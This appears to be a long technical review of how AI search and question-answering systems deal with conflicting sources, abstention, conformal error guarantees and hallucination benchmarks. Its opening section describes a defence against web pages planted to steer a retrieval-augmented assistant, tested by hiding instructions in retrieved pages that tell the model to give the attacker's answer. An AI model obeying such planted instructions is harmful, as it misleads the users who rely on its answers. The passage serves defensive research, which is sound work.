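Copied errors are usually accidents, but people also plant pages to change what a search assistant tells its users, for example to have it recommend their product. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, designed a defence that uses both agreement between pages and their search ranking, on the reasoning that an attacker will find it harder to reach the top of the results than the bottom. It has four steps:

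1. The model answers the question separately from each page, and the system drops pages that don't address it.
2. A second, smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other.
3. The system finds the largest set of pages with no contradictions among them. If several sets are equally large, it picks the one with the higher-ranked pages.
4. The model answers the question again, using only the pages in that set.

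If pages 1, 2 and 3 are consistent and so are pages 1, 2 and 5, but 3 contradicts 5, the system keeps 1, 2 and 3.

The researchers tested the defence by placing hidden instructions in one of ten retrieved pages, telling the model to give the attacker's answer. These are the accuracies for GPT-4o-mini on two sets of questions:

| | No attack | Top-ranked page attacked | Lowest-ranked page attacked |
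|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, no defence | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| Natural Questions, no defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41% |
| Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

The defence lowered accuracy by at most one point when there was no attack, and it prevented most of the damage from attacks. Results were similar when the attacker's pages contained plain false statements instead of instructions. In a version for 50 pages, accuracy fell only gradually as the attacker took over up to 40% of them, starting with the lowest-ranked.

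Shen and colleagues also prove that the chosen set is very likely to contain no planted page if there are enough pages, the attacker controls at most a fifth of them, and the contradiction detector rarely errs. The last condition is hard to meet. When eight of ten pages are honest, the detector must report a false contradiction between honest answers less than about 6% of the time. The detector they used is wrong about 9% of the time on a standard benchmark, though only some of those errors are false contradictions.

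The defence works against a minority of pages that contradict the rest. It fails if the attacker's pages are the only ones on the topic, or if most of the honest pages copy the same error. In the five-source example, S3, S4 and S5 form the largest set that agrees on Halevy's employer, so the system would discard the two correct sources and answer "Washington". It would do better if it first merged pages with a common origin.

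Search assistants can also learn to look for separate origins. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to judge whether an answer's citations were independent and whether the answer dealt with conflicts between sources, then used its judgements as the reward for training another model to write answers. On 512 questions with the retrieved pages held fixed, the share of answers citing sources with at least two independent origins rose from 31% to 62%, as judged by a third model.

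### Abstaining when the evidence conflicts

Sources can also share a bias without copying one another, as when a person's exercise plan and diary are both too optimistic. Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026) tested whether a personal assistant can answer questions from such records in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*. They simulated 30 days in the lives of 480 people, ran the simulation four times, and turned each person's month into five records: a long-term profile, a planner, a daily self-report, an activity log and device data. Each record had typical faults, such as an outdated profile or missing days of device data. With 18 questions per person in each run, this gave 34,560 cases with known answers. The system had to choose from three or four options or skip the question.

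| Method | Accuracy if it must answer | Coverage if it may skip | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the records | about 69% | – | – |
| Best language model | 70.0% | 95.4% | 71.0% |
| Best trained statistical method | 80.3% | 78.3% | 85.3% |

Relying on the single best record for each question gave the right answer 77.3% of the time, well above the majority vote, because several biased records could outvote an accurate one. The best statistical method learned from labelled examples how each record tends to distort each kind of fact. By skipping some questions, it gave up roughly 13 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 8 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer loses more than about 1.6 times the points a right answer earns. The language models seldom skipped and gained less than two points from doing so.

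The language models' weakness was mostly in resolving conflicts, not in reading the records. GPT-5.4 scored 71.4% when it received the same extracted facts as the statistical method. Telling the models how each record was biased improved their scores by only 0.8 to 5.9 points. But the comparison favours the statistical method because it trained on simulated people from the same generator as the test. Real people's records are unlikely to be distorted so regularly.

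The evidence-chain fact-checker, which abstained on six of 95 claims, is a much weaker test. Yang gave GPT-5.4 web search, two academic search tools and the ability to run code, with up to eight rounds to gather evidence. The model itself then decided whether the evidence was good enough for a verdict, and graded its sources, with direct computation highest and its own memory lowest.

Three of the six withheld claims were true and three were false. Five relied on ordinary web pages, as did most of the claims the system answered, yet Yang takes the five as a sign that the system is cautious about weak evidence. The simpler search system made only two errors on all 95 claims, so it must have got at least four of the six right. The grades also describe a source's type, not its origin, so ten copies of one web page could look like ten pieces of evidence.

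### Requiring two independent sources

A system could require two independent sources before it accepts a claim, as many newsrooms do before they publish one. Applied strictly, this rule would withhold true claims that have only one origin. Thousands of pages state that Jon Fosse won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, but practically all of them trace back to the announcement by the Swedish Academy, which awards the prize. The rule would withhold that claim, as well as a birth date that appears only in a civil register.

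Log-odds pooling avoids this difficulty because a single source can be reliable enough. If an official record includes 99% of true claims of a given kind and 0.1% of false ones, finding such a claim there multiplies its odds by 990. That raises its probability from 20% to 99.6%, which is more than two of the ordinary pages in Wu's example would raise it.

Whether a system accepts a widely repeated myth depends on what it counts. Berti-Equille and colleagues give the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism as an example of a persistent rumour. This belief, which reduced vaccination in Britain, came mainly from a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* that the journal retracted in 2010. A rule that counts publishers would accept the claim at once, while a rule that counts origins would withhold it if the system could trace the pages back to that paper. But many pages repeat the claim without citing anything,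 and the system may count two of them as separate origins. Counting origins also ignores the large studies that found no link, which pooling would count against the claim.

Metales and colleagues tested the two-origin rule on real news articles into which they had inserted true and false claims. Their software grouped reports that seemed to be copies, and the rule accepted a claim once it appeared in two groups. They compared the rule with having phi4 judge each claim, either from every report or from one report per group.

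| | Two groups required | phi4, every report | phi4, one report per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 50% | 51% | 49% |
| False: copied word for word | 1% | 57% | 9% |
| False: reworded by a model | 10% | 67% | 14% |
| False: reworded with invented details | 45% | 67% | 34% |
| False: two outlets coordinating | 99% | 62% | 61% |

Half of the true claims had a single origin by design, and the rule withheld essentially all of them. In an earlier simulation, where 80% of the true claims had a single origin, the rule accepted only 22% of true claims. The 1% figure for copied claims is too favourable because the same software had originally found those groups of copies. In the simulation, the software recognised each copy 92% of the time, and 57% of copied false claims passed. One missed copy is enough to count as a second source, and the chance of missing at least one copy in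 ten is 57%.

A system can avoid the worst of these losses by accepting a claim from a single origin when that origin decides the fact or officially records it, and requiring two origins otherwise. It would then accept the Swedish Academy's announcement but withhold a medical claim that rests on one paper. It would still accept a lie that two outlets agreed to publish, since neither copied the other.

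## Setting the threshold from data, and what the guarantees promise

A threshold calculated from the harms of false acceptance and abstention works only if confidence scores are accurate probabilities, and language models' scores are often far too high. Instead, a developer can choose a target error rate and look for a threshold that meets it on a *calibration set*, which consists of labelled examples not used for training or testing. The score then only has to rank true claims above false ones, so it can be a confidence score or the number of sources that agree. If the sources share errors, their false agreements count as errors in the calibration set, so the developer doesn't have to estimate how strongly the errors are correlated.

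A low error rate on a few examples can be luck. If a threshold accepts 20 calibration claims and all of them are true, the real error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Several methods turn such counts into guarantees, but two guarantees of "90%" may limit different kinds of error.

### What a 90% guarantee can mean

Let α be the share of errors that the developer will tolerate, for example 10%. A method can offer any of these:

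- A *whole-answer guarantee*: with probability at least 1 − α, every claim that remains in an answer is true.
- An *accepted-error guarantee*: at most a share α of the accepted answers are wrong. This is a limit on selective risk.
- A *detection guarantee*: the system catches at least a share 1 − α of the false claims.

Suppose a system accepts ten claims in each of 100 biographies, and one claim in each biography is false. Only 10% of the accepted claims are false, but every biography contains a false claim. A system can also meet a 90% whole-answer guarantee by deleting every claim from 90 of 100 answers, because an empty answer contains no false claims. It meets the guarantee even if all ten remaining answers contain a false claim.

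A detection guarantee doesn't limit selective risk, because that also depends on the mix of true and false claims. A checker that catches 90% of false claims and passes 90% of true ones has a selective risk of 4.5% when 30% of the claims are false, but 20.6% when 70% are.

Some methods limit the hallucination rate, the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) calibrated Qwen3-8B this way on competition mathematics, with a target of 6.5%. On one benchmark the model answered 5.8% of the questions wrongly, which met the target. But it answered only 16.6% correctly, so about 26% of its answers were wrong.

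### Conformal factuality

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses the scores of past examples to give a guarantee about the next one, without assumptions about how the model works. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used it to give long answers a whole-answer guarantee. Their method, *conformal factuality*, has five steps:

1. A language model splits each calibration answer into separate claims, and people label each claim true or false.
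2. The system scores every claim. The score that worked best counted how many of five further answers from the same model also contained the claim.
3. For each calibration answer, the developer finds the *lowest safe threshold*. At this threshold, and at every stricter one, all the remaining claims are true.
4. The developer sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of calibration answers and the brackets mean rounding up.
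5. The system removes every claim below that threshold from each new answer, and a model joins the rest into a text.

Suppose an answer about Jon Fosse claims that he won the 2023 Nobel Prize (score 0.9, true), wrote "Septology" (0.8, true), was born in Bergen (0.6, false) and wrote "Melancholy" (0.4, true). The lowest safe threshold is just above 0.6, and it removes the false claim but also the true one about "Melancholy".

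With 100 calibration answers and α = 0.1, the formula gives 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so the developer rounds up and takes the 91st smallest threshold. If the new answer comes from the same process as the other 100, its own lowest safe threshold, which is unknown, is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 91st calibration threshold is therefore 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th would give only 89.1%, which is below the 90% target.

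A strict target needs a large calibration set. For α = 1%, the developer needs at least 99 answers. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the system can meet the guarantee only by removing every claim.

The 90.1% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and the success rate from any one set can be lower. With 100 answers, the chosen threshold's true success rate falls below 90% in about 45% of draws and below 85% in about 5.5%. Mohri and Hashimoto tested this by repeatedly splitting 50 answers into halves, one for calibration and one for testing. The average success rate closely matched the target, but the rates from individual splits had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, partly because each test half had only 25 answers.

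GPT-4 wrote the answers. On biographies, fewer than a third of its answers were wholly true. Filtering raised this to about 80% while keeping about half of the claims. On search-engine questions and mathematics problems, about three-quarters of the answers were already wholly true. Filtering raised that share by about 15 percentage points, and removed roughly a quarter of the claims from the search-engine answers and a tenth from the mathematics answers. A looser version of the method guarantees only that a chosen fraction of the remaining claims is true, but loosening the requirement gained little.

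The guarantee doesn't cover what the filter leaves out. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people of that name, and the filter kept only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that joining the remaining claims into readable text neither adds nor removes claims, but *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that a model rewriting the filtered text may fabricate new ones.

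### Chains of reasoning

Filtering claims one at a time works badly for an argument, because later steps depend on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about points on a straight line. The solution calculates the slope in two ways and then sets the two expressions equal. The filter removes the errors later in the solution, but it also removes the second expression. The step that sets the two equal remains, so the reader can't follow the argument, even though every remaining claim is true.

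Their extension requires *coherent factuality*, meaning each claim must follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. GPT-4o draws a graph that links each claim to the claims it depends on. The system considers only sets of claims that include everything their members depend on. It orders these sets from most cautious to most complete and uses conformal prediction to decide where in that order to stop. On mathematics problems, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping at least 80% of the claims. Calibration that ignored the graph did not meet the target.

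The guarantee holds only if the graph includes the dependencies that matter. Rubin-Toles and colleagues can't prove that GPT-4o's graphs always do, though they report that the graphs were good enough in practice. Mo, Tan and Zhang object in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) that the true dependencies may be unavailable. Their system for scientific problems checks each statement as the model writes it and tries another continuation when a statement breaks a physical law.

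A coherent argument may still fail to answer the question. For example, the first two steps of a correct eight-step solution count as coherently factual on their own. Mo and colleagues report 91.7% scientific validity for their system but only 50.1% accuracy on PhyX, a set of physics problems.

### Certifying the error rate of accepted answers

For short answers, users usually care more about an accepted-error guarantee. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026), whose method is called CIC, obtain one in much the same way. The model answers the calibration questions, and the developer marks each answer right or wrong. For each candidate threshold, the developer counts the accepted answers and the errors among them, then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. The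 system uses the most lenient threshold whose bound is at most α.

Both methods can use the *Clopper-Pearson bound*, which the statisticians C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. Suppose a threshold accepts n answers, of which w are wrong. The bound is the error rate R at which w or fewer errors would occur with probability exactly δ:

Σ C(n, k) Rᵏ (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = δ, summed over k from 0 to w

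Here δ is the permitted chance that the bound is too low, often 5%. With three errors among 100 accepted answers, the measured error rate is 3%, but the bound at δ = 5% is 7.6%. A developer with a target error rate of 5% would therefore have to reject that threshold or collect more examples.

With no errors, the formula reduces to (1 − R)ⁿ = δ. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence then requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least 299 accepted answers. If one of the accepted answers is wrong, the minimum rises to 473.

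| Error rate to certify | Accepted answers needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Withheld answers don't count towards these totals. If the threshold accepts 60% of the questions, getting 299 accepted answers takes about 500 labelled questions. Thirty samples from each of ten questions can't replace 300 separate questions, because the samples for a question can all repeat the same error. The system that corrected misquoted scripture used 30 of its 50 annotated answers to set its threshold. Even if it had accepted all 30 and made no errors, the upper bound on its error rate would be 9.5%.

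*Hoeffding's inequality* gives a simpler bound, the measured error rate plus √(log(1/δ)/2n). It is also valid but needs far more data when errors are rare. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% with no observed errors would take nearly 15,000 accepted answers instead of 299.

### Choosing among many thresholds

The figure of 299 applies to a single threshold that the developer chose in advance. If a developer tries many, an unsafe one may pass by luck. For ten unsafe thresholds that each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 50%. The standard correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With M thresholds and no errors, Chen and Li give the number of accepted answers needed as

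⌈log(δ/M) / log(1 − α)⌉

For a 1% error rate at 95% confidence, this is 528 with ten thresholds and 757 with a hundred.

*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids the correction. The developer tests thresholds in a set order, from strict to lax, and stops at the first failure. The first threshold has to accept a reasonable number of answers, because a single accepted answer, even a correct one, gives a bound of 95%. Wang and colleagues require every stricter threshold to pass too. Taken literally, this includes thresholds that accept only one or two answers and can't pass, so a working version has to start at a laxer threshold.

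Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee with the correction but leave it out of their experiments because they say they use fixed-sequence testing. Fixed-sequence testing stops at the first failure, but their published algorithm continues and keeps the last threshold that passes. With Vicuna-13B, an older open model, on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the algorithm found a threshold for a 5% target in only 14 of 100 random splits of the data. The average test error in those 14 was 5.5%, which is consistent with thresholds passing by chance. At looser targets, average error rates stayed below the target. Zong and colleagues are more careful. They choose a threshold for a model's stated confidence using either the correction or an ordered test, and treat the interval around each point on the error curve as descriptive.

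The same experiments show how much coverage a guarantee can remove. On TriviaQA, with semantic entropy as the score and the Clopper-Pearson bound, four of the seven models had these results:

| Model | Errors if it answers everything | Splits with no threshold for a 5% target | Questions answered at 5% | Questions answered at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 0 of 100 | 62% | 99.9% |
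| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 0 of 100 | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 34 of 100 | 24% | 52% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 99 of 100 | 30% | 57% |

The coverage figures leave out splits with no threshold, so Vicuna's 30% comes from one split. With the Hoeffding bound, six of the seven models had no threshold for a 5% target in any split.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that the Hoeffding bound often kept more right answers than Clopper-Pearson on CommonsenseQA. They score a trial as zero if its test error exceeds the target, which favours the more cautious Hoeffding bound. Hoeffding can't be accepting more answers, because the Clopper-Pearson bound is never higher. At a 15% error target, their Clopper-Pearson version kept 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's right answers, 36 percentage points more than an earlier conformal method.

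### When no threshold qualifies

A developer can work out the least that any system must withhold before running a calibration method. Suppose a share μ of all answers is wrong and the target is a lower share α. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that the system must withhold at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of them. In the running example, 300 of 1,000 claims are false, so a 10% target requires withholding at least 222. Even a score that ranks every true claim above every false one can accept only the 700 true claims and 78 false ones. A real score has to withhold more. On a set of real search queries where the models were wrong about 80% of the time, a 10% target would require withholding at least 78% of the answers.

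Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, using open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and targets of at most 20%. Only 51 to 80 combinations, depending on the bound, had a qualifying threshold, and nearly all of those thresholds met their targets on test data. Combining several scores improved ranking slightly but produced no guarantee that a single score hadn't already produced. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a score's ability to rank errors doesn't certify the error rate of the answers it selects. If no threshold qualifies, the developer can relax the target, improve the model or gather more evidence before deciding.

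### What the calibration set has to match

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same process as the calibration examples. Experiments that split one benchmark at random meet this assumption by design, so they test only the calculation. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, for example moving from trivia to search queries. The error rate of accepted answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold as results came in failed just as often.

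A monitor given the right answer to every question, including those the system declined to answer, kept to the target in all 16. Few deployed systems have that information. Kotte proves that no method that ever answers can guarantee the limit if it gets feedback only on the answers it gives and the questions can change in any way.

The model can also change while the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models at different temperatures (how random the sampling is) and levels of quantization (storing the model's weights less precisely to save memory). Changing these settings shifted the distribution of scores enough that tests using the same settings as calibration substantially overstated reliability in use. A company that quantizes its model therefore needs to calibrate it again.

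Even when nothing changes, the guarantee holds on average, not for each kind of question. Suppose answers to 900 easy questions each have a 5% chance of containing a false claim, and answers to 100 hard ones each have a 55% chance. The overall rate is 10%, so the system meets a 90% whole-answer guarantee even though most of its answers to hard questions contain a false claim. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 extension by Cherian and colleagues that makes the guarantee hold within chosen groups of prompts, such as topics or question types. Using smaller groups takes more labels overall. Certifying a 1% error rate separately for ten topics with the Clopper-Pearson bound would take at least 2,990 accepted answers, 299 for each topic.

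The labels must also be right. If a grader misses half of the wrong answers, a certified error rate of 1% may be a true rate of 2%. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many mistakes in earlier crd-workers' labels that they labelled the claims themselves. For open questions, Wang and colleagues by default count an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference reaches a cut-off, and Dong and Shinnou do the same with a lower cut-off. An answer with the wrong year can be very similar to the right one, so these guarantees limit how often an answer falls below the cut-off, which is not exactly how often it is false.

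### Conformal factuality with retrieved documents

Many systems give the model documents to answer from, an approach called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested conformal factuality in such systems on biographies, mathematics problems and search-engine questions. They supplied reference material sufficient for answering, so poor retrieval could not have caused the failures they found.

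The usual measure of success counts an empty answer as factual. If a filter empties 60 of 100 answers and 30 of the other 40 are wholly true, the measured rate is 90%, but only 75% of the non-empty answers are wholly true. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the share of answers that keep at least one claim, the success rate among those answers, and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. At strict targets, every scoring method they tested kept few of the true claims, and many answers came out empty.

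They then calibrated the filter on 50 answers that GPT-4 had written for Mohri and Hashimoto's study and used it on answers from smaller models. The share of wholly true answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics and at strict levels. The share stayed much closer to the target when they calibrated on 50 answers from the model under test instead. Some scores seemed to work despite the mismatch, but they kept far fewer true claims and did not work consistently when the researchers changed the model.

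Another test replaced 10, 25 or 50% of the true claims in each answer with false ones that the model rated as claims it might have written. The share of wholly true answers fell sharply below the target. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee, but many more answers then came out empty. Replacing a quarter of an answer's true claims is a severe test, since almost every long answer then contains a falsehood. Still, the result shows that recalibration can restore the guarantee without making the answers useful again, because the scores still can't separate true claims from false ones.

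Larger scorers were not reliably better. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did about as well as the 32-billion-parameter one at preserving enough correct information to answer the question. A much smaller *entailment* model, which judges whether a document supports a claim, matched or beat language models asked to rate each claim. The paper reports that the entailment model used over 100 times less computation, but its estimates for a single run imply about 30 times less than gpt-oss-20b. The difference grows if gpt-oss-20b rates each claim several times.

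### A detector that flags everything

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested a detection guarantee for answers based on documents. The main scores used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. An answer far from every retrieved document got a high score, on the theory that it was more likely to be a hallucination. Sinha calibrated the threshold on known hallucinations alone, so that at least 95% of new ones should score above it. With 629 examples, this is the 32nd lowest score. The combined score, which also included an entailment model, gave these results:

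| Dataset | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 96% | 0% |
| HaluEval, errors from ChatGPT | 95% | 100% |
| RAGTruth, errors from several models | 95% | 88% |
| WikiBio, errors from GPT-3 | 97% | 50% |

The guarantee held to within one percentage point on every dataset, but on HaluEval the detector also flagged every faithful answer, whereas an uninformative score would have flagged about 95% of them. With the target relaxed to 80%, the detector still flagged 90% of faithful answers, again more than random flagging would. The WikiBio figure is rough because 92% of the 238 texts contained hallucinations, leaving only about 19 faithful ones.

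A swapped answer is easy to detect because it belongs to another question. Sinha examined 30 of ChatGPT's errors and found that 87% were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences, which stay close to the document in meaning. In one test, GPT-4o-mini judged the HaluEval answers directly and caught 67% of the hallucinations while flagging 7% of the faithful answers. At the same detection rate, embeddings would flag about 78% of the faithful answers.

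If these rates carried over to the 1,000 claims in the running example, the embedding detector would accept about 16 false claims and no true ones, a selective risk of 100%. GPT-4o-mini would accept 651 true claims and 99 false ones, a selective risk of 13%, but it has no guarantee.

Sinha's entailment scores also did badly on HaluEval. One flagged every faithful answer, and a stronger combination of two models flagged 57%. Chen and colleagues got better results with entailment, but they compared separate claims with a reference text, mainly in biographies. They also judged entailment against language-model scorers that themselves lost many true claims at strict targets. Sinha scored whole answers by their weakest sentence and required the detector to catch 95% of the hallucinated ones. An entailment model can therefore match a larger scorer in one system and be useless in another. A developer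 has to test it on errors the deployed model makes, because swapped answers would have made even the embedding detector look almost perfect.

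## What abstention costs, and how to abstain less

A system that withholds every claim never accepts a false one, but it is useless. Most language models have had the opposite fault of answering too often. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested for both errors with 6,000 short factual questions on business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The models had no search engine and were instructed to answer only if they were confident. The net score, given per 100 questions, adds 1 point for a right answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong one and counts an abstention as zero. At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth with a score of zero.

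### Accurate models that guess, cautious models that abstain

Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, launched version 1.1 in October 2026 with 3,000 questions, leaving out those that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 has led the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* since the model's release in November. Its accuracy is 79% and its net score is 67, so it is wrong on about 12% of the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) covers three other models, including two cautious ones from Google. The last two columns of the table show the same answers rescored with larger penalties for errors.

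| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partly right | Net score | If an error loses 3 | If an error loses 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.5 | 37.5 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 42 | 30 |

Fable is clearly best at the benchmark's own penalty of 1, which corresponds to an acceptance threshold of 50%. At a penalty of 3, Fable, Carbon and Argon are too close to rank, given the rounding. At a penalty of 9, Argon is best, although it answers only half of the questions correctly. Both Claude models would score higher at that penalty if they never answered.

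Each row is one point on a model's risk-coverage curve. A developer could withhold Fable's least confident answers. If Fable's confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one, this could remove all 12 errors and keep all 79 right answers. The prompt also did not mention penalties of 3 or 9, so the models could not adjust to them.

Models can get nearly the same net score while answering very different shares of the questions. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, September 2026) used the first version of the benchmark. Argon got 50% of the questions right and about 8% wrong, for a net score of 42, while GPT-6 Astra got 63% right and about 20% wrong, for a net score of 43. Argon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, and otherwise Astra is.

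All these scores treat silence as free. Suppose an abstention loses A points, because the user has to look elsewhere, and an error loses L. Answering is then better than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds

(L − A)/(1 + L)

With L = 3 and A = 0, the threshold is the usual 75%. If an unanswered question loses 1 point (A = 1), the threshold falls to 50%. A user who has no other way to find the answer should therefore accept riskier answers than one who can easily look it up.

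### How 24% wrong answers become a 73% hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right:

wrong / (wrong + partly right + withheld)

In the September results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore failed to answer 33 correctly and gave wrong answers to 24 of those 33, or 73%. Wrong answers made up about 26% of its right and wrong answers together, though a reader could easily mistake the 73% for that share.

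The rate is useful because it measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of holding back. But it can rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.1 learned the right answers to the nine questions in every 100 that it had declined to answer or got partly right, it would have 76 right answers and the same 24 wrong ones, and its hallucination rate would rise from 73% to 100%.

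This also affects the company's overall ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of its Intelligence Index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. Under those weights, if the model learned the nine answers, it would gain 0.9 points for accuracy but lose about 1.4 for hallucination, lowering its overall score by about half a point.

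The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because the model answered more often when unsure, but its net score still rose by 7 points over Opus 4.8. The gain in right answers must therefore have exceeded any rise in wrong ones by 7 per 100 questions. Whether that made it a better model depends on the penalty for an error.

A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, either. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%.

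Rates from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable. Argon's was 15% on the first version and 4% on version 1.1. The share of questions answered wrongly is the accuracy minus the net score, so a reader who has both doesn't need the rate. A reader who has only the rate and the net score can still calculate that share. Opus 5.5 has a rate of 50% and a net score of 48, so it must get about 65% right and 17% wrong.

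### Answers that change from day to day

Benchmarks usually test each question once, and most people who use a chatbot also ask only once. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the replies by hand on five criteria, including consistency and transparency. Consistency meant giving materially the same answer over time and when the question was reworded. Transparency included communicating uncertainty and citing good sources.

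Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the sensitive civic questions. But some gave outdated information as if it were current, and several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The charity also found a few clear failures of consistency, including one model that did not give a coherent answer.

Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong, but the types of failure matter for choosing a remedy. An answer that changes from Sunday to Monday has low self-consistency, so repeated sampling could catch it, although a user who asks once sees only a confident reply. A chatbot may give the same outdated benefit rate every day, and that error would pass the check. Abstaining would be a poor response to the questions about the four nations, because the chatbot has a correct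 answer for one nation and only needs to say which.

### Moving along the curve or improving it

Training can make a model abstain more without making it better at choosing when to abstain. If the model only withholds its least confident answers, it moves along the same risk-coverage curve and loses correct answers along with wrong ones. The curve improves only if the model makes fewer errors at the same coverage.

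A common summary is the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), the average selective risk as coverage grows from the single most confident answer to all of them. A lower AURC is better. If one of four answers is wrong, risk at full coverage is 25% however the answers are ranked, but AURC depends on the ranking. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the risks are 0, 0, 0 and 25%, and AURC is 0.06. If it has the highest confidence, the risks are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, and AURC is 0.52.

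*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) trained models to reduce this area directly. The model answers a batch of questions and states its confidence in each answer. The training program ranks the answers by confidence, then rewards right ones and penalises wrong ones, with larger amounts for higher-ranked answers. In a batch of four, the least confident answer would gain or lose 0.25 points and the most confident 2.08.

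They compared this with a reward for right answers only and with one that adds a penalty for poor calibration. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on HotpotQA:

| Training reward | AURC | Accuracy on the most confident 10% | Accuracy on the most confident 50% | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% | 0.56 |
| Right answers and calibration | 0.51 | 53.5% | 50.4% | 0.05 |
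| Ranking | 0.44 | 66.0% | 57.2% | 0.24 |

The ranking reward improved the curve at lower coverage by giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It did not teach the model more facts, since the three versions made similar numbers of errors at full coverage. The version with the best calibration did not have the best ranking. On six other sets of questions, the ranking reward lowered AURC from the untrained model's 0.44 to 0.41, while the other two rewards raised it.

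With a strict accuracy target, the model still answered very few questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all three versions were right 57 to 59% of the time when they answered everything. Luo and colleagues chose thresholds meant to give 75% accuracy and applied them to 1,273 new questions. The version trained on ranking answered 3.0% of them and got 78.9% right, or about 30 out of 38. With so few answers, the true error rate could be as high as 35% (Clopper-Pearson bound, 95% confidence). The threshold was already at a stated confidence of 100%, so the developer could not raise it further.

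The developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate component, a *learned selector*, to choose among its answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-14B. The baseline was a filter that applies the threshold to a calibrated version of P(True), the model's rating of its own answer. The learned selector scores the same candidate answers, using a copy of the model lightly retrained on 8,000 answers labelled right or wrong.

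| TriviaQA, 2,000 questions | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, 65% threshold | 40.2% | 23.0% |
| Selector, 65% threshold | 41% | 16.2% |
| Filter, 85% threshold | 0.1% | 0% |
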